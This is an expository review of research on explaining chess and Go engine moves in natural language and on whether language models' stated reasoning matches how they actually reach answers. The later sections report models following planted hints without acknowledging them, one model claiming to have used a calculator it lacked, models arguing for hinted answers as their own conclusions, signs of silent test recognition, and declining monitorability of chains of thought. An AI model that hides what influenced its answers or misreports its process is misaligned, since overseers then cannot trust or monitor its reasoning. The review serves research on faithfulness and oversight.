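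The scoring also treats AlphaZero's choice as the only right answer. In one puzzle AlphaZero, playing Black, chose a pawn move that forces a draw. The grandmaster objected that other moves also led to a draw but gave White chances to go wrong, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to prefer drawing moves that give the opponent such chances. The preprint presents another puzzle, in which several moves were about equally good, as a failure of the method for selecting puzzles. The team had chosen not to require that AlphaZero's move be clearly better than the alternatives, partly because such a filter would have left mostly tactical puzzles.

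The scores therefore measure agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the grandmasters played better chess. A strong engine could have rated each move they chose, as KataGo did in the studies of Go professionals. A grandmaster who found a different but equally good move would then have received the same score.

Some of AlphaZero's moves may also be good only for a player who can calculate as AlphaZero does. In one position it kept the queens on the board despite a threatened attack on its king, because it had found a tactical defence several moves later. The grandmaster said that the threat would have been a worry and that the defence was hard to spot. A player who learned only to keep the queens on in such positions might do worse than before.

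The team taught the concepts entirely through examples, so it didn't have to describe them. Chess coaches often set puzzles on a theme too, but they can usually name the theme and correct a pupil who has misunderstood it. Here a grandmaster could have found the right move with the wrong idea in mind, and there was no correct statement of the concept to compare that idea with. The rule about wrong reasoning helped only where the mistake appeared in the comments. Describing such moves in words, or inventing new words for the concepts behind them, is a separate problem.

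### A concept that one grandmaster did not learn

The preprint describes a case in which the teaching failed. The concept involved giving up material for space and active pieces. Before the lesson, the grandmaster solved a puzzle based on the concept by advancing a kingside pawn, as AlphaZero did, but missed some of the finer points of the plan. In a puzzle after the lesson, AlphaZero again chose space over winning back material, this time by advancing a queenside pawn. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could keep the extra material by moving a rook to c5. AlphaZero's search had included the same reply and rated the rook as badly placed there.

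So the grandmaster had found both the right move and Black's reply, but judged the resulting position differently. After the lesson, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. Schut and colleagues call this overthinking and suggest that the players fell back on familiar strategies. It could also mean that the examples taught them which moves to consider but not when those moves work. Go professionals still have a similar difficulty with quiet positions.

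"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" suggests that this concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples. That may be right, but a few puzzles are weak evidence of either failure or success. The paper presents the whole experiment as a proof of concept and says that a larger study is needed. The researchers chose players of this rank because they expected that only experts at the limit of human knowledge could learn ideas from beyond it, but such players have little time.

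They also propose letting grandmasters try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. Go and chess players can already do this with other programs. The method is distinctive because it selects examples that are supposed to share an idea. To measure how much this selection helps, researchers could give some players puzzles from a single concept and others equally difficult puzzles from many concepts, with both groups getting the same time to study AlphaZero's lines. AlphaZero's code and games are private, but the team has published the puzzles from the experiment. Other researchers could also look for new concepts in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design.

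## Putting the moves of chess and Go programs into words

Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world chess champion, said in a 2026 interview that people can still disagree with a chess engine but "have lost the ability to explain why". Engines have made strong moves available to everyone. When Anand was young, he assumed that any Soviet opponent knew more than he did, and he told Lichess, a free chess site, that engines have evened out such differences. But players still have to work out for themselves the reasons for an engine's moves.

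The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles had the same problem, because nobody could state the concepts behind the puzzles. Several teams have since used language models to write explanations. A language model can write a fluent reason for any move, good or bad, so the teams needed ways to test the explanations. One test is to give an explanation to a player and see whether they play better. Another is to treat it as a claim about the board and check whether it separates good positions from bad in a set the model never saw. An explanation can pass both tests without describing how the engine chose its move.

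### From engine lines to a plan

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes Anand's remark and applies the first test. An engine can supply a move for any position, so in principle it contains a complete plan, but the plan is far too long to write down. For a puzzle in which the player makes three moves and the opponent two, with about 35 possible replies at each of the opponent's turns, a full plan would list 2,521 moves. Cui and colleagues keep only the player's best move and the opponent's three strongest replies at each turn, according to Stockfish. They give the remaining 25 moves to a language model and ask it to describe the plan briefly.

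In one puzzle, White's queen captures a knight on d5 and Black's queen recaptures. White's knight then moves to c7, where it checks the king and attacks the queen at once (a fork), so White wins the queen back and comes out a piece ahead. A children's chess book explains this in one sentence, calling the capture a temporary sacrifice that works because of the fork. The text by o3, an OpenAI language model, gives the same moves and adds what to do if Black defends the queen instead of recapturing, but it mistakenly calls the captured knight a pawn.

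A player might do well with a plan only because the opponent makes the expected replies. The team therefore takes up to three replies at each of the opponent's turns, asks the player to answer each one, and continues from the answer that Stockfish rates worst. At the end it converts Stockfish's rating into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.368 × lead in pawns))

An even position scores 0.5 and a two-pawn lead about 0.68.

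Thirty university students each solved 30 puzzles from the children's book: ten without help, ten with the book's solution on the screen and ten with o3's text. The team rotated the puzzles so that each one appeared in all three conditions. These were the average scores:

| Help | Up to three replies | Main line only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| Book's solution | 0.531 | 0.573 |
| o3's text | 0.513 | 0.604 |
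| Best possible | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of text helped. Against several replies, the book's solutions closed about a third of the gap between unaided play and the best possible score, and o3's texts closed about a quarter. When only the main line counted, o3's texts helped more. Cui and colleagues suggest that the model's texts convey the main line well but are less successful with the alternatives, which is a little surprising because o3 spelled out more of them than the book did. Perhaps a student given a list of moves looks for the next one on it even after an unexpected reply, when a student told only that the point is a fork would look for a fork. But the two texts' scores differ by only 0.018 on one measure and 0.031 on the other, and scores within each condition had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the reversal may be due to chance.

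When o3 was the player, it gained more from its own texts than from the book's in both versions of the test, so a language model is a poor substitute for a student in such experiments.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether naming the right concept is enough. Lichess labels its puzzles with themes such as "fork" or "king safety". On 100 of these puzzles, o3 scored 0.622 without help and 0.611 with the labels. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, improved from 0.195 to 0.320 with the labels, but reached 0.580 with a text based on the engine's lines. The label "fork" doesn't show where the fork is. When the team asked the models to turn the labels into advice, the models had to find the moves themselves, and in one puzzle both recommended a queen capture although the only legal capture was with the king.

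o3's texts improved when the model was asked to criticise and revise them, but gpt-oss-120b's got worse. In one puzzle where Black was about to come out a rook ahead, gpt-oss-120b's revised text described the game as essentially lost for Black.

The students' gains are limited evidence that the text explained the moves, because it stayed on the screen while they solved the puzzle it described. They could follow "capture on d5, then move the knight to c7" without understanding why it works. As a player, o3 did better with the bare tree of moves (0.851) than with the text (0.813). The AlphaZero study set a harder task by giving the grandmasters new puzzles after the lesson. Nobody has yet tested whether students who read these texts do better on the next puzzle without them.

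### Properties that hold in new positions

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, apply the second test. They ask why Stockfish prefers one particular move to another. The answer must be a property that any position either has or lacks, written as a short piece of code so that a computer can check it.

Press and Golubev took 100 positions from master games in which the best move keeps an advantage of about a pawn and an alternative loses it. Stockfish played several continuations from each move, which produced good positions after the best move and bad ones after the alternative. They added a third group, called nearby negatives, which follow the same moves as a good position until almost the end, when the player makes a weaker move and loses the advantage. Nearby negatives look much like good positions, so they expose properties that separate the first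 two groups only by accident.

In one of the positions, the best move was a pawn capture on d4 and the second best a queen capture on b5. The property "Black has a pawn on d6" was true after the first and false after the second. But the pawn says little about why one side is better, and it was still there in a nearby negative. A property's score is its lowest success rate on eight new positions of each kind. This table uses invented counts to show how the scoring works:

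| Property | True in good positions | False in bad positions | False in nearby negatives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black has a pawn on d6 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |
| The opponent's king is exposed | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |

When language models had to propose properties after seeing four good and four bad chess positions, they mostly chose accidental ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 once proposed that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. This property fitted the examples but was also true of every nearby negative position, so it scored zero.

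Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, starts by building a stock of general properties. In each of 100 rounds, a language model proposes one property, and a program checks it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. The program keeps the property if it is more common in the winning positions by over one percentage point and does not largely duplicate a better one. Being ahead in material, for example, was true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. To explain a particular move, BinProp picks up to three properties from the stock that fit the sample positions, and a language model puts them into sentences.

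These are Fable 5's average scores in four games:

| Game | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.031 | 0.296 |
| Go | 0.159 | 0.314 |
| Shogi | 0.269 | 0.327 |
| Draughts | 0.355 | 0.241 |

All eight language models in the study improved in chess and Go. In draughts Fable 5 was the only one that got worse.

The improvement in chess is large, but the scores are still low. A score is the worst of three success rates, so a rule that tossed a coin for each position, and therefore explained nothing, would average about 0.35. That is more than Fable 5 achieved with BinProp in any of the four games, so a typical BinProp property still fails badly on at least one of the three groups.

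Some of the properties would also be hard to learn from. Nineteen of Fable 5's 20 chess properties combine several ideas. One can be true because of a profitable capture, pressure on a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king, as long as the player's pieces are safe and the player isn't behind in material. Someone who knew only that this property held would not know which of these to aim for. This complexity may be unnecessary, because Claude Opus 5 scored almost as well in chess (0.291) and 20 of its 30 properties use a single idea.

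Fifteen titled chess players compared BinProp's explanations with the ones the same models gave when asked directly. They saw two positions and chose the text that better explained why one was better for White or Black. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes 50%, so they may have had no preference. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. On questions where everyone agreed, they preferred BinProp's explanations in 74.6% of choices, but that interval (48.4% to 94.7%) also includes 50%.

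### What these explanations leave out

BinProp uses Stockfish's ratings and lines of play but never examines the calculation behind them, and Press and Golubev do not claim that their explanations reproduce the engine's reasoning. Stockfish now rates positions with a neural network, so its rating no longer comes from a sum that people can read. Two engines with the same ratings and lines but different networks would get the same explanation, even if it matched the reasoning of only one of them or of neither.

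Starting from a network's activations doesn't guarantee a better text. Kim and colleagues (2025) built a system that runs probes for 21 human concepts on the network of Leela Chess Zero and has a language model write about the five most relevant. In Press and Golubev's test, its commentary scored 0.051 with Fable 5 as the language model. For a knight move in one of Anatoly Karpov's games, the system wrote that the knight stood in the centre. BinProp's explanation combined material, king safety and attacking pressure, and held up much better in new positions.

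Plans written by an adapted version of Cui and colleagues' method scored only 0.024. The plans are meant to tell a player which moves to make, not to name a lasting property, so the low score does not count heavily against them. It shows that the two tests measure different things. A text can guide a student through one puzzle without containing anything that applies to another, and a general truth about king safety may not help anyone find the next move.

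Press and Golubev also applied BinProp to AlphaGo's move 37. They compared it with the three alternatives KataGo ranked highest, followed the play after each for eight moves, and found three properties that held after move 37 but not after the others. Commentators in 2016 had no contrastive explanation of this kind. But eight moves is a short span for judging a wall whose value emerges so gradually. A property can also correctly describe how move 37 differs from the alternatives without being a reason to prefer it, especially since some of them were about as good.

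### False claims in fluent commentary

A text can improve play even if some of its statements are false, as o3's did despite calling a knight a pawn. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, check such statements with ACT-Eval, a system that uses a language model to split commentary into small claims and then tests each with chess software. According to one commentary, a queen move to e4 centralised the queen, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared an invasion along the e-file. The queen had moved to the centre, but it didn't attack b4, and a pawn blocked the file.

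The team had six language models explain moves in 325 positions. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, made false claims 22.0% of the time. When it could consult Stockfish and look up where the pieces stood, this fell to 9.2%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 10.8% false claims without these tools and 7.5% with them. A small open model exceeded 50%. The remaining errors were mostly about tactics, such as claiming that a combination works when the opponent has a defence.

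A commentary can be accurate and still leave out the main ideas behind a move. For 125 of the positions, Hebbar and colleagues had a list of ideas drawn from expert commentary. Gemini with tools mentioned 60.9% of them, the best result. GPT-5.4 mentioned about 44% with or without tools, so checking facts made its commentary more accurate but didn't help it cover more of the experts' ideas. The lists are incomplete, and a commentary got no credit for sound ideas that weren't on them. ACT-Eval was also somewhat strict. In a sample of 25 commentaries, it credited them with 33% of the listed ideas on average, while two strong amateurs credited them with 41–47%.

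Asking another language model to grade the text is a poor alternative. Hebbar and colleagues gave an earlier automatic judge 264 commentaries in which at least half the claims were false according to ACT-Eval. The judge still gave 39.8% of them at least four points out of five for relevance. ACT-Eval itself accepted 21% of the 29 claims that four strong amateurs had all confidently marked as false, compared with 48% without chess tools. The true error rates may therefore be higher than the reported ones.

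### Programs that choose a move and explain it

In all these cases an engine or a person had already chosen the move. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built QUEEN, a program that both chooses moves and explains them. They connected a network from Leela Chess Zero, which plays very well without search, to a small language model that knew little about chess. At first they left both parts unchanged and trained only some new vocabulary for squares and pieces and the connections between the two parts. The training questions began with where the pieces stood and progressed to what would be possible after a series of moves.

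The team then showed the combined model 15,000 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger OpenAI model, and improved its play in seven rounds. In each round:

1. QUEEN explained a position and named three promising moves.
2. It explained the positions that would follow from those moves.
3. Another language model merged these explanations into a new one for the original position.
4. The team discarded the result if its line of play was worse than the original's, and trained QUEEN on the rest.

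This resembles AlphaZero's training, in which the network learns to imitate its own search, except that the search results are in words. QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median Lichess grandmaster's rating of 2730. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, reached 2201.

The explanations improved less than the play. QUEEN's first move was free of serious error in 97.1% of 1,000 positions from human games, but a third of its supporting lines contained a mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much weaker player, graded the texts for their use of chess ideas and gave QUEEN's 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61. Bhaskar and colleagues found that QUEEN named tactics that were not on the board, and they suspect that such errors pass from one round of training to the next. The scores need caution because GPT-5.6 Sol graded its own texts, and because the judge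 in Hebbar and colleagues' study was lenient toward false commentary. But leniency here would make QUEEN's texts look better than they are.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, did something similar for Go with a language model called LoGos. They had KataGo analyse 10 million positions and wrote the results out in a fixed form: who is to move, several candidate moves with their continuations, and a conclusion. They mixed these texts with human Go commentary and with worked solutions in mathematics and programming. After training on this mixture, LoGos practised on new positions and received a reward that depended on its move:

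| Move chosen | Reward before deductions |
|---|---|
| KataGo's first choice | 1 |
| Second or third choice | 0.8 |
| Fourth to tenth choice | 0.6 |
| Any other move, in the right format | 0.4 |

LoGos's reward fell by up to 0.1 for an inaccurate estimate of the chance of winning and by up to 0.2 for choosing a move that KataGo rated below the best one. The reward did not depend on whether the explanation was true.

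LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.6% of test positions, slightly more often than a network that imitates top human players. Strong amateurs then examined 226 of its answers. They judged 218 of the moves to be right, but only 121 of the explanations for those moves were correct, while 60 were ambiguous and 37 were wrong. Go has more than 600 technical terms, and LoGos sometimes misused them. It also wrote phrases such as "establishing strong positional influence", which fit so many opening moves that the amateurs could hardly call them wrong.

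*TsuGO* (2026), a study of problems about saving or capturing groups, reports an explanation that missed the task. The correct first move was in the upper right, but LoGos chose a move at the bottom right and wrote a general commentary on the game. One case shows only that this can happen, and LoGos had learned to continue whole games rather than solve local problems.

### Whether a Go term matches the board

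Vague praise is hard to check, but some Go terms have exact definitions. A move is *atari* if it leaves an enemy group with one liberty, so the opponent must respond or risk losing it. A move is *sente* if the opponent has to answer it locally, which lets the player choose where to play next. An atari is usually sente, but not if the threatened stones are worth less than a move elsewhere.

Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, used these definitions to test a version of LoGos they had further trained on Go terms and commentary. They built 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the location of a single stone. A certain move was atari in the first position of each pair, but in the second, the stone's new location gave the enemy group an extra liberty, so the same move was no longer atari and was a serious mistake. By KataGo's estimate, the average chance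 of winning after that move was 48.0% in the first position and 4.6% in the second.

LoGos labelled the move correctly in both positions in only 14.6% of the pairs. In 58.1% it labelled the move atari both times. It seems to have learned that atari tends to involve a crowded group with few liberties, but not to count the liberties reliably. It also did worse with larger groups, recognising 69.8% of ataris against two stones and 58.0% against five or more. KataGo's trouble with rings also involved the safety of large groups, but LoGos failed in ordinary positions that a beginner could judge by counting liberties.

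When LoGos wrongly called a move atari, it often misjudged the move too. The team looked at positions where the move was not atari and LoGos clearly favoured either that move or a much better one elsewhere. LoGos favoured the weaker move 90.8% of the time when it had called that move atari, compared with 50.0% when it had used another term. Such clear preferences were rare, because LoGos usually rated both moves as winning or both as losing. Chen and colleagues tested only one model and did not study whether the word caused the preference. LoGos gives the term before the estimated chance of winning, so the word could have influenced the estimate, but a misreading of the board could also have caused both errors.

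### Whether the explanation had any part in choosing the move

When a language model describes an engine's choice, its explanation cannot have affected the move, because the engine had already chosen it. It is unclear whether the explanation affects the move in QUEEN and LoGos, which each produce both with the same network. A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so a written explanation can affect the move only if it comes before the move.

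LoGos writes its analysis before giving its move, and there is some evidence that this helps. Ma and colleagues trained another version whose initial Go examples contained only the next move, without the candidates and continuations. After the same practice with rewards, it matched KataGo's candidates less than 50% of the time, compared with 88% for the version trained on the longer texts. Writing out possible moves and replies probably works partly as a search. But the remarks about influence and territory could still have no effect on the move, which would fit the finding that many of them are wrong while the moves are right.

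In a shortened example from Bhaskar and colleagues, QUEEN describes the position in general terms, names the best move and then gives the opponent's reply and the follow-up. Because the reply and follow-up come after the move, they cannot have influenced the choice in that answer, although similar texts in training may have taught the network to choose well. The team checked whether QUEEN just copies the move that Leela's network rates highest and then makes up a reason. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time, so plain copying is unlikely. But when several moves are almost equal, a small disturbance can change which one ranks first, and a program that makes its own choice can still invent the reason afterwards.

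Whether a model's written reasoning matches its moves seems to depend on how it was trained. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained language models on chess in several ways and then rewarded them for good play. Models first trained to predict only the best move became the strongest players, but their written reasoning became inconsistent with the moves they chose. Models first trained on sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning matched their choices. The paper calls this reasoning faithful. Faithful reasoning must agree with the move, but agreement is not enough to show that reasoning is faithful, because a text written to justify a move would also agree with it.

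A model's written explanation can be wrong even when the model holds the correct information. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained a small model so that a probe could read KataGo's estimated chance of winning from the model's activations during a Go commentary. The probe picked the right one of ten ranges 81% of the time. In a parallel experiment with computer code, a probe could read a program's properties almost perfectly, yet the model's written explanation described a different program. For example, the model labelled a sorting routine correctly and then wrote that the code added up a list. Such mistakes are no surprise, because the training data deliberately paired code with the wrong explanations, but they show that this mismatch is possible.

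A more direct test would be to change the text before the model chooses its move. If LoGos has written that a group is about to die, an experimenter could replace this with a statement that the group is safe and let the model continue. If it still chose the move that saves the group as often as before, the original statement probably had little effect on the choice.

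## Whether language models can report how they reached an answer

Unlike AlphaGo, a language model can respond when someone asks why it made a choice. To check its explanation, researchers need independent evidence of how the model made the choice. They have had such evidence in a few cases, either because they traced the calculation inside the network or because they planted something in the question that changed the model's answer.

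### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the sum of 36 and 59 and told it to answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had found the answer, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found that the network had used a different one.

The researchers used a substitute network like the one in the Dallas experiment, whose features are mostly inactive and often respond to something a person can name. They worked backwards from the answer to calculate how much each active feature had contributed. To find out what each feature responded to, they ran all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted the ones that activated it. A feature for totals near 92 appears as a diagonal stripe, and a feature for particular last digits appears as a regular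 grid.

Claude had used two paths at once:

- The rough path combined "about 36" with "about 60" and gave "about 92".
- The last-digit path combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and gave "ends in 5".

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together determine the answer without carrying anything.

The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for the last digit of either number. The last-digit path shut down, but the rough path barely changed. This is evidence against carrying, because a carried 1 would make the tens depend on the last digits. Claude's answers were less informative. With the 6 suppressed, it answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9, but the school method also gives 98 for 39 + 59. With the 9 suppressed, it answered 91, which neither method explains.

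A clearer result came from a text that contained no sum. Claude was completing a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960, and the feature for 6 + 9 helped it predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Claude's account was therefore partly right, since one path did combine the 6 and the 9. But the researchers found nothing that matched the carrying or the separate addition of the tens that Claude described. The substitute network only approximates Claude, so it may have missed a step. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and did not find the school method either. They propose that these models represent numbers along a spiral and add them using the "Clock" algorithm.

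The mismatch between how Claude adds and how it explains addition is understandable, because it learned the two separately. A model can predict the totals in its training texts using any method that produces the right digits. To predict how people explain a sum, it has to describe carrying, but training didn't require that description to match the method it uses to add.

### Reasoning written before the answer

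Claude gave its account of the sum after it had worked out the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer.

Even in a single model, some of this reasoning is faithful and some is not. When Claude Haiku 3.5 had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was taking the root of 64, and its active features showed it doing so. In another problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it could not calculate the cosine. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and it seems to have guessed. When the researchers added that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4, Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, and its features showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. The "calculation" also changed to fit other results the researchers suggested, but suggestions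 about the square root did not change Claude's answer.

Tracing features in this way is slow. Yanda Chen and colleagues used a quicker test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to an answer, such as a user's opinion or what looked like an answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

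Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

The results depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's main judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure accepted any text with certain keywords, such as a mention of the professor, and sent only the remaining cases to three other language models. These are the rates for the five hints that consisted of added text:

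| Hint | Main judge | Keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A model that mentions the professor and then presents the answer as its own conclusion would pass the keyword test but not the stricter one. The method also changes how the 12 models rank. Qwen3.5-27B comes first on the keyword test and seventh with the main judge.

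DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's study, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a different standard for acknowledgement and possibly an updated version of the model. Some of the unacknowledged hints may not have affected the answer. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and a model that is unsure of an answer may change it for other reasons. In that case, it would be accurate for the model to leave the hint out of its reasoning.

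The models mentioned the hint much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. A keyword count found references to it in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress mention of the hint in their answers. The gap doesn't establish this, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, but someone who reads only the answer would still get a false impression of how the model reached it.

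*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also write unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, where nobody has planted a hint. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and supports it with different arguments. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not fully faithful.

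### Hints that a model has to work out

Some calculations are too long for a model to do without writing anything down. If it needs the written steps to use a hint, a reader should be able to see that it used one. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this idea, which came from earlier work on Google's Gemini models, on eleven models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simple hint gave the wrong answer directly, while a complex one gave it only through a calculation. For each model they used 60 science questions that it answered correctly at least half the time, and measured:

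undisclosed use = share of questions where the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint − share where it gave that answer with no hint

This corrects for answers that the model would have given anyway. It counts all questions, not only those where the answer changed, so the results are not comparable with Young's percentages.

Undisclosed use of simple hints ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always disclosed them. The figures for the newest models may overstate undisclosed use, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now show users only a summary of the reasoning, which can omit a hint that the full text mentioned.

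The fall may have occurred because the models needed to write the calculation down, or because they were less willing to follow a hint once they had spelled it out. Dhoot and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

Models also differ in what they can do without writing out the steps. Most of the models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8's accuracy fell by at most 12 percentage points without them. As models improve, they may therefore be able to use more complex hints without showing it in their written reasoning. So far they usually write the steps down even when they don't need to. No model followed hints silently more than 30% of the time on any of five kinds of puzzle. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that this is a habit from training, which further training could remove. OpenAI reported a substantial fall in how well people can monitor the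 reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI adds that this result rests largely on tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring.

Dhoot and colleagues also followed one open model, OLMo-3, through its training. After learning from example answers, it followed simple hints more often than at any other stage, but it also acknowledged them most openly. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the planted answer was different and wrote that it would give the planted one. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between pairs of answers, it followed fewer hints. When it did follow one, it tended to argue for the hinted answer as if it had reached that answer itself. This result comes from a single family of models, but it shows that training can make a model's answers more accurate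 while making its explanations less faithful.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do not rely on the model's own account. They train two further networks, both copies of the model under study:

1. The team records the activations h of one layer while the model processes a word.
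2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its own list of activations, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two lists.

The team measures success with

score = 1 − (average error ÷ error from always guessing the average activations)

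If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The team first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a model might be processing at each point in a text. It then penalised the verbalizer for departing too far from the style of those summaries.

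The descriptions helped the team explain some odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the team to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. In another case, the team asked Opus 4.6 to do a calculation with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and a trace of its features supported this.

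The team also edited descriptions to see whether this changed the model's behaviour. In one test, Claude was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Claude's activations. In about half the attempts, the second line then ended with "mouse" or "house".

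But the descriptions also contained many false statements. One description, for a passage about Korean history, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than statements about details, and statements that recurred over several words were more often true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

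### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the right activations. They imagine a description which says that the activations respond to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. The second is the actual explanation, but it could be false without lowering the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

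The team's own results support this criticism of the score. In early experiments without the training on summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the score went up. The team also deleted individual statements from descriptions and found that removing true statements hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones. However, this test covered only statements about the text Claude was reading, not statements about what Claude was doing with it.

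The editing experiments are better evidence, and one of them tests the objection well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions did. When the team changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the model's activations, it gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they added a random change of the same kind.

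Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may work like a new instruction. This is a fair point, since adding a reason can change a decision whatever the original reason was. A diner who chose the fish for its price will still order something else on hearing that it has gone bad. But without the formula in its instructions, Claude always gave an odd number, so the formula did cause the even ones. The contrastive explanation "It answered 42 rather than 41 because even numbers were rewarded" is therefore well supported by the changes to the instructions and the activations. The reconstruction score adds nothing to that support. The result is fragile, because the team could not reproduce the behaviour through the public version of the model.

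The objection matters most where no such comparison can settle the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for signs that Claude recognised safety and ability tests as tests. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those Claude never wrote that it might be in a test. The signs became less common when the team made the questions more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that these results show a difference in the activations between tests and ordinary use, but that the difference might reflect the artificial style of the questions rather than a belief about being tested. The descriptions also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, apparently because both were conversations about designing tests.

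Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". The paper more modestly recommends using the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld accept that use, and suggest editing the part of a description offered as an explanation and marking it as unverified if the edit leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

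### What a model can detect about itself

A verbalizer is a separate network, so its descriptions don't show what the original model can report. Researchers can test that by altering a model's activations and asking it to report any change. They can check its answer because they know what they altered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, which found that models can sometimes name a concept that an experimenter has added to their activations.

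When a model reports a concept that an experimenter has added to its activations, the report depends on the model's internal state, unlike Claude's textbook account of how it adds numbers. But the added concept also makes related words more likely, so a model with "bread" added to its activations might write "bread" without having detected anything. The report would be more convincing if the model said that something was unusual before it wrote any word connected with the concept, and did not say so when the experimenter had added nothing.

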